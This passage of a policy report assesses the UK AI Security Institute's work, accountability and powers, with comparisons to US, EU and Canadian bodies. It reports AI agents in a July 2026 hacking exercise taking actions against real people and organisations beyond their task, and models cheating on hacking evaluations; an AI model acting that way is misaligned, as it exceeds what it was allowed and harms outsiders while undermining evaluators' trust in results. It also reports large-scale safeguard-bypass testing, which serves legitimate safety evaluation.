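| Canada, April 2024 | Not established | Not established | At most 15 | At most 15 |

Britain took 14 months from the Taskforce's announcement to publish test results, and the United States took 13. Britain took only seven months from the announcement of its institute, because the Taskforce had already hired researchers and negotiated with companies. Both British figures fall by about three months if the case studies that UK AISI published in February 2024 are included. The American institute did well for a body that began without a team, though its first published test was joint work with Britain.

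The EU's "agreement" is the code of practice, which developers signed in summer 2025. The Canadian and European figures for tests refer to an exercise on AI agents that the institutes' international network published in July 2025. Singapore and Britain led that exercise, so it is poor evidence of how quickly Canada or the EU could have run a test alone.

An early agreement with developers did not always bring prompt access to their models. Britain had its first promise from developers within about two months, but in 2024 the House of Commons science committee found that UK AISI could not get some developers' models for testing before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the MPs asked the next government to identify any developer that had refused. The American institute waited ten months for its first agreements, then tested a model within about two months.

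The bodies also differ in their budgets, duties and powers, which makes them harder to compare. Britain's institute has a far larger budget than the American one. American staff spent much of their first year on documents that President Biden's order required. The EU had less need of agreements because it knew it would be able to demand information from August 2026. The last column also depends on each body's willingness to publish. If CAISSI were starting today and published nothing, it would look slow however many models it tested. With so few bodies and so many differences between them, the table cannot show how much a fast start helps.

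### What the institutes have produced

In UK AISI's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it wanted the institute to ensure that Britain and the world were "not caught off guard" by progress in AI. The figures below come from the institute, *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* in the business magazine Raconteur, and an article by CEPA, an American think tank.

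| Output | Amount | What the number leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 16 by November 2024, more than 30 by 2026 | How many before release, and how thoroughly |
| Attempts to get past safeguards | 1.8 million on 22 unnamed models, with more than 62,000 harmful results | Which weaknesses the developers fixed |
| Weaknesses found in GPT-5 | More than a dozen, all fixed before release | Whether OpenAI would have found them anyway |
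| Grants for alignment research | 60 projects, £27 million including partners' money | What the research will achieve |
| Grants for research on AI's effects on society | 20, of up to £200,000 each | What the research achieved |

If each harmful result came from a separate attempt, about 3 per cent of the attempts to bypass safeguards succeeded (62,000 ÷ 1.8 million). Every model's safeguards failed at least once. A safeguard that stops 97 attempts in 100 will frustrate a casual user, but it won't stop someone who can automate thousands of attempts.

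The institute has published far fewer evaluations than it has run. Raconteur counted only two detailed published evaluations, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. After the o1 report in December 2024, the institute's blog lists no evaluation devoted to named new models until one covering three Claude models in November 2025. The institute published more in 2026, including tests of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

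Most of these reports followed model releases rather than the summit calendar, but announcements that need less explaining tended to appear around summits. The institute announced its 60 alignment grants, for example, on 19 February 2026, the fourth day of the New Delhi summit.

Some of the research is useful for planning. In July 2026 the institute estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A minister can use the gap to estimate how much time is left to prepare before an ability that one company controls becomes available to almost anyone.

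The tests quickly become too easy. In December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed the hardest cyber range the institute had built. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to complete a long series of steps, as a real attacker would. Once a model completes every step, testers cannot tell how much further it could have gone.

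Scores can mislead in other ways. The institute found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so a model may score well without the skill the test was meant to measure. It also found that the usual limits on an agent's computing affect the result, and a tight limit can make a model look weaker than it is.

Inspect, the institute's free testing software, may have had the widest reach. It handles the routine parts of an evaluation, such as sending prompts, letting a model use tools, holding long conversations and having a second model grade the answers. By November 2024 other governments and some leading developers were using it, and the institute released dozens of ready-made evaluations for it that month. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the United States. Shared software makes it easier for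 one laboratory to repeat another's test, but it doesn't show whether the test was a good one.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should avoid becoming a research funder, because that could overstretch its technical staff, who are its most important asset. The alignment grants already make it a funder to some extent. But most of the field's open questions are too large for about 100 technical staff to answer alone.

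As a regulator, the EU's AI Office has produced a code of practice and issued formal requests for information. Canada's institute has published guidance for evaluators. The American institute, CAISI, has written guidelines and assessed Chinese models, but when it signed new testing agreements in 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear what standards CAISI would apply.

### From a finding to a change

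The number of tests an institute has run shows how active it is. Judging whether its work made a model safer requires knowing what the developer did with the results and what the developer would have done without them.

GPT-5 is the clearest public case of a developer fixing problems that an institute found. According to a CEPA article, UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before the model's release in 2025. The article gives no details of the flaws or the repairs, and its author held a policy fellowship named after Google, whose models the institute also tests. OpenAI's own testers might have found some of these weaknesses, but the result is still much better than a report that nobody acts on.

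Claude Fable 5 is a less encouraging case, since Anthropic released it after UK AISI had found ways round its safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but that figure does not show how many were fixed. In January 2025, TIME concluded that the institute had not yet proved it could use its tests to make AI systems safer. The later GPT-5 fixes partly answer that criticism.

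There is less evidence that tests changed a government's decision. UK AISI's work on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 led to advice for British companies and regulators, which is useful but leaves the decision to them. In 2026 the White House began to reconsider its hands-off approach to AI, which Cybersecurity Dive attributes to Anthropic's announcement that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly. The first warning came from Anthropic, though UK AISI published its own evaluation within a week and may have strengthened the case for reconsidering.

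Officials also planned to turn results into decisions. In early 2025 the institute was working on "capability thresholds", levels of ability that would indicate severe risk and could trigger stricter regulation. Nearly two years later, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still put missing risk thresholds at the top of their list of gaps in British policy (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Testers can say what a model is able to do, but how much risk the public should accept is a political question. The committee agreed and assigned such decisions to the government, accountable to Parliament. Ministers are therefore at least as much to blame for the delay as the institute is.

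### Who can question the institute

UK AISI is part of a ministry and is not a separate legal entity, so ministers answer for it. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, sent her questions about OpenAI's July break-in to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In the committee's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what companies had to report after such an incident and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough.

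In the same letter, Onwurah also called it a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford, chair of the research funding agency ARIA, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his public post. ARIA has the statutory protection from ministers that UK AISI lacks, but such protection evidently does not determine how close a public body's leaders may be to the companies.

The National Audit Office audits the accounts of government departments, which include the institute's spending. Auditors can establish whether officials spent the money as Parliament intended and sometimes whether it was good value. They are less able to judge whether a test of biological knowledge measures a real danger.

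Parliamentary committees can ask broader questions, but they need witnesses to attend. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet UK AISI for an inquiry on AI and the workforce. Narayan and two other ministers had given evidence on 8 July, at a session that the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, called the inquiry's final panel (Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026)).

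The institute took almost two months to confirm the request, then offered a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. On 7 September Byrne complained to its director, Henry de Zoete, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026) that "this is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." He asked for a reply by 15 September and sent a copy to Narayan.

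The institute moved to a new ministry in July and discovered a serious incident in its own testing at the end of that month. Those events might excuse a late meeting, but they hardly excuse weeks without a confirmed reply.

The complaint seems to have worked. On 13 October, 36 days after the letter, the institute appeared in public before the committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. MPs first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then questioned four AI companies about their work with the institute. The institute appeared last, alongside senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This order let MPs ask the people who test the companies' models about what the companies had said.

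MPs and the public still rely on what the AI Security Institute publishes to check its work. The institute says it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. TIME reported that the institute often withholds both its findings and the companies' responses for security and intellectual property reasons.

Those are good reasons to withhold a working method of defeating a safeguard, or details of how a company built its model, but weaker reasons to withhold totals. Each year the institute could publish how many serious weaknesses it had reported, and how many of them the developers had fixed before release, fixed later or left unfixed. Companies might object if readers could guess which company the figures described, but with more than 30 models tested, combined figures should identify few of them. The figures would also help settle the argument about whether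 the tests change anything.

Outsiders check some of the work. In December 2025 the journal *Science* published the institute's study of how chatbots persuade people, and anyone can inspect the code of its free software. The research is easier for outsiders to check than the confidential tests of unreleased models, which matter most to the public.

Congress votes on the American institute's funding every year, and its committees can question NIST, as the House science committee did in December 2023. Companies can challenge the EU AI Office's decisions in court. The British institute cannot order companies to do anything, so there is little to challenge in a British court.

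### An incident in the institute's own tests

In late July 2026, AI agents in a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute acted against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the task, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious attempts failed because people were cautious, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

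The institute then responded in stages:

- On 28 July its security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.
- On 4 August it published its account, having notified the online platform that the agents had used and contacted other people affected. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests.
- On 28 September it published a simulation study, which found that GPT-6 Astra attempted one similar kind of attack more often than earlier OpenAI models had.
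- On 1 October it announced that most testing could resume.
- On 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes the AI Security Institute made before resuming. The institute restricted agents' internet access, began monitoring tests while they ran, and reconsidered how it designed its tests and the environments they run in. Staff from several teams worked on this with the National Cyber Security Centre, and some of the work is still to come.

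The institute published its report quickly, within a week, even though Britain has no general duty to report such incidents. It was also fairly candid, acknowledging that its own choices, including open internet access, had partly enabled the behaviour. It admitted that it had set up some tasks wrongly and had no monitoring designed to catch such actions as they happened.

But the institute was investigating itself. It said it planned to have METR, the American evaluator, conduct an independent review, and the two were still working out the review's scope in August. METR has the expertise but is not a complete outsider, because it was one of the Taskforce's first partners in 2023.

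Fast growth could have contributed to the incident. An organisation that goes from one researcher to about 200 staff in three years may outgrow its procedures, and new staff may assume that somebody else has checked an old decision. The institute came closest to describing such a problem when it admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It attributed the delay to the pace of the models and did not mention its own growth in the report.

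There are also reasons to doubt the explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic are much larger and have more money for security, yet they had comparable incidents in their own tests. The exercise compared an old cyber range with a new one, so it was not a last-minute check before a model's release, and the nearest summit was months away. Growth is a possible cause, but there is no direct evidence for it. A review could test the idea by finding out who last approved the internet access and when, and whether anyone was responsible for reviewing it afterwards.

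### Success without the power to insist

Supporters can make a good case that the institute has succeeded. In three years Britain has gone from having almost nobody who could test a frontier model to having a team whose software other governments use. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work "invaluable". CEPA quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a frequent critic of British AI policy, calling some of its work "world-leading". Herbie Bradley, who helped set the institute up, attributes its success to early political support, freedom to operate, money and talented staff. He saw how the institute hired and worked, so he is more convincing on the last three than he would be on its overall success, because he has an obvious interest in its reputation.

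Critics mostly accept that the staff are good but object to what happens when a company disagrees with them. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". Outsiders therefore have to trust that the institute stands firm, though none of this shows that anyone softened a finding.

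Another weakness is the institute's limited independence from ministers. In November 2024 it welcomed the government's plan to put it on a statutory footing as a critical step towards "the power and independence required" for its work. That has still not happened two years later. The institute's leaders have access to the top of government, but only while the prime minister of the day is interested. They wrote to the Prime Minister on 29 November 2026, and Downing Street published the letter the next day.

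Reformers disagree about whether the institute should have the missing powers itself. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes an independent technical body that works at arm's length from ministers and does not regulate. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Parliament's human rights committee wants a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain.

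The two proposals could be combined, with UK AISI testing models and another body acting on the results. Companies might then keep treating the testers as partners. But they would know that anything they showed the institute could reach a regulator, and they might show it less unless the law also gave the institute a right of access.
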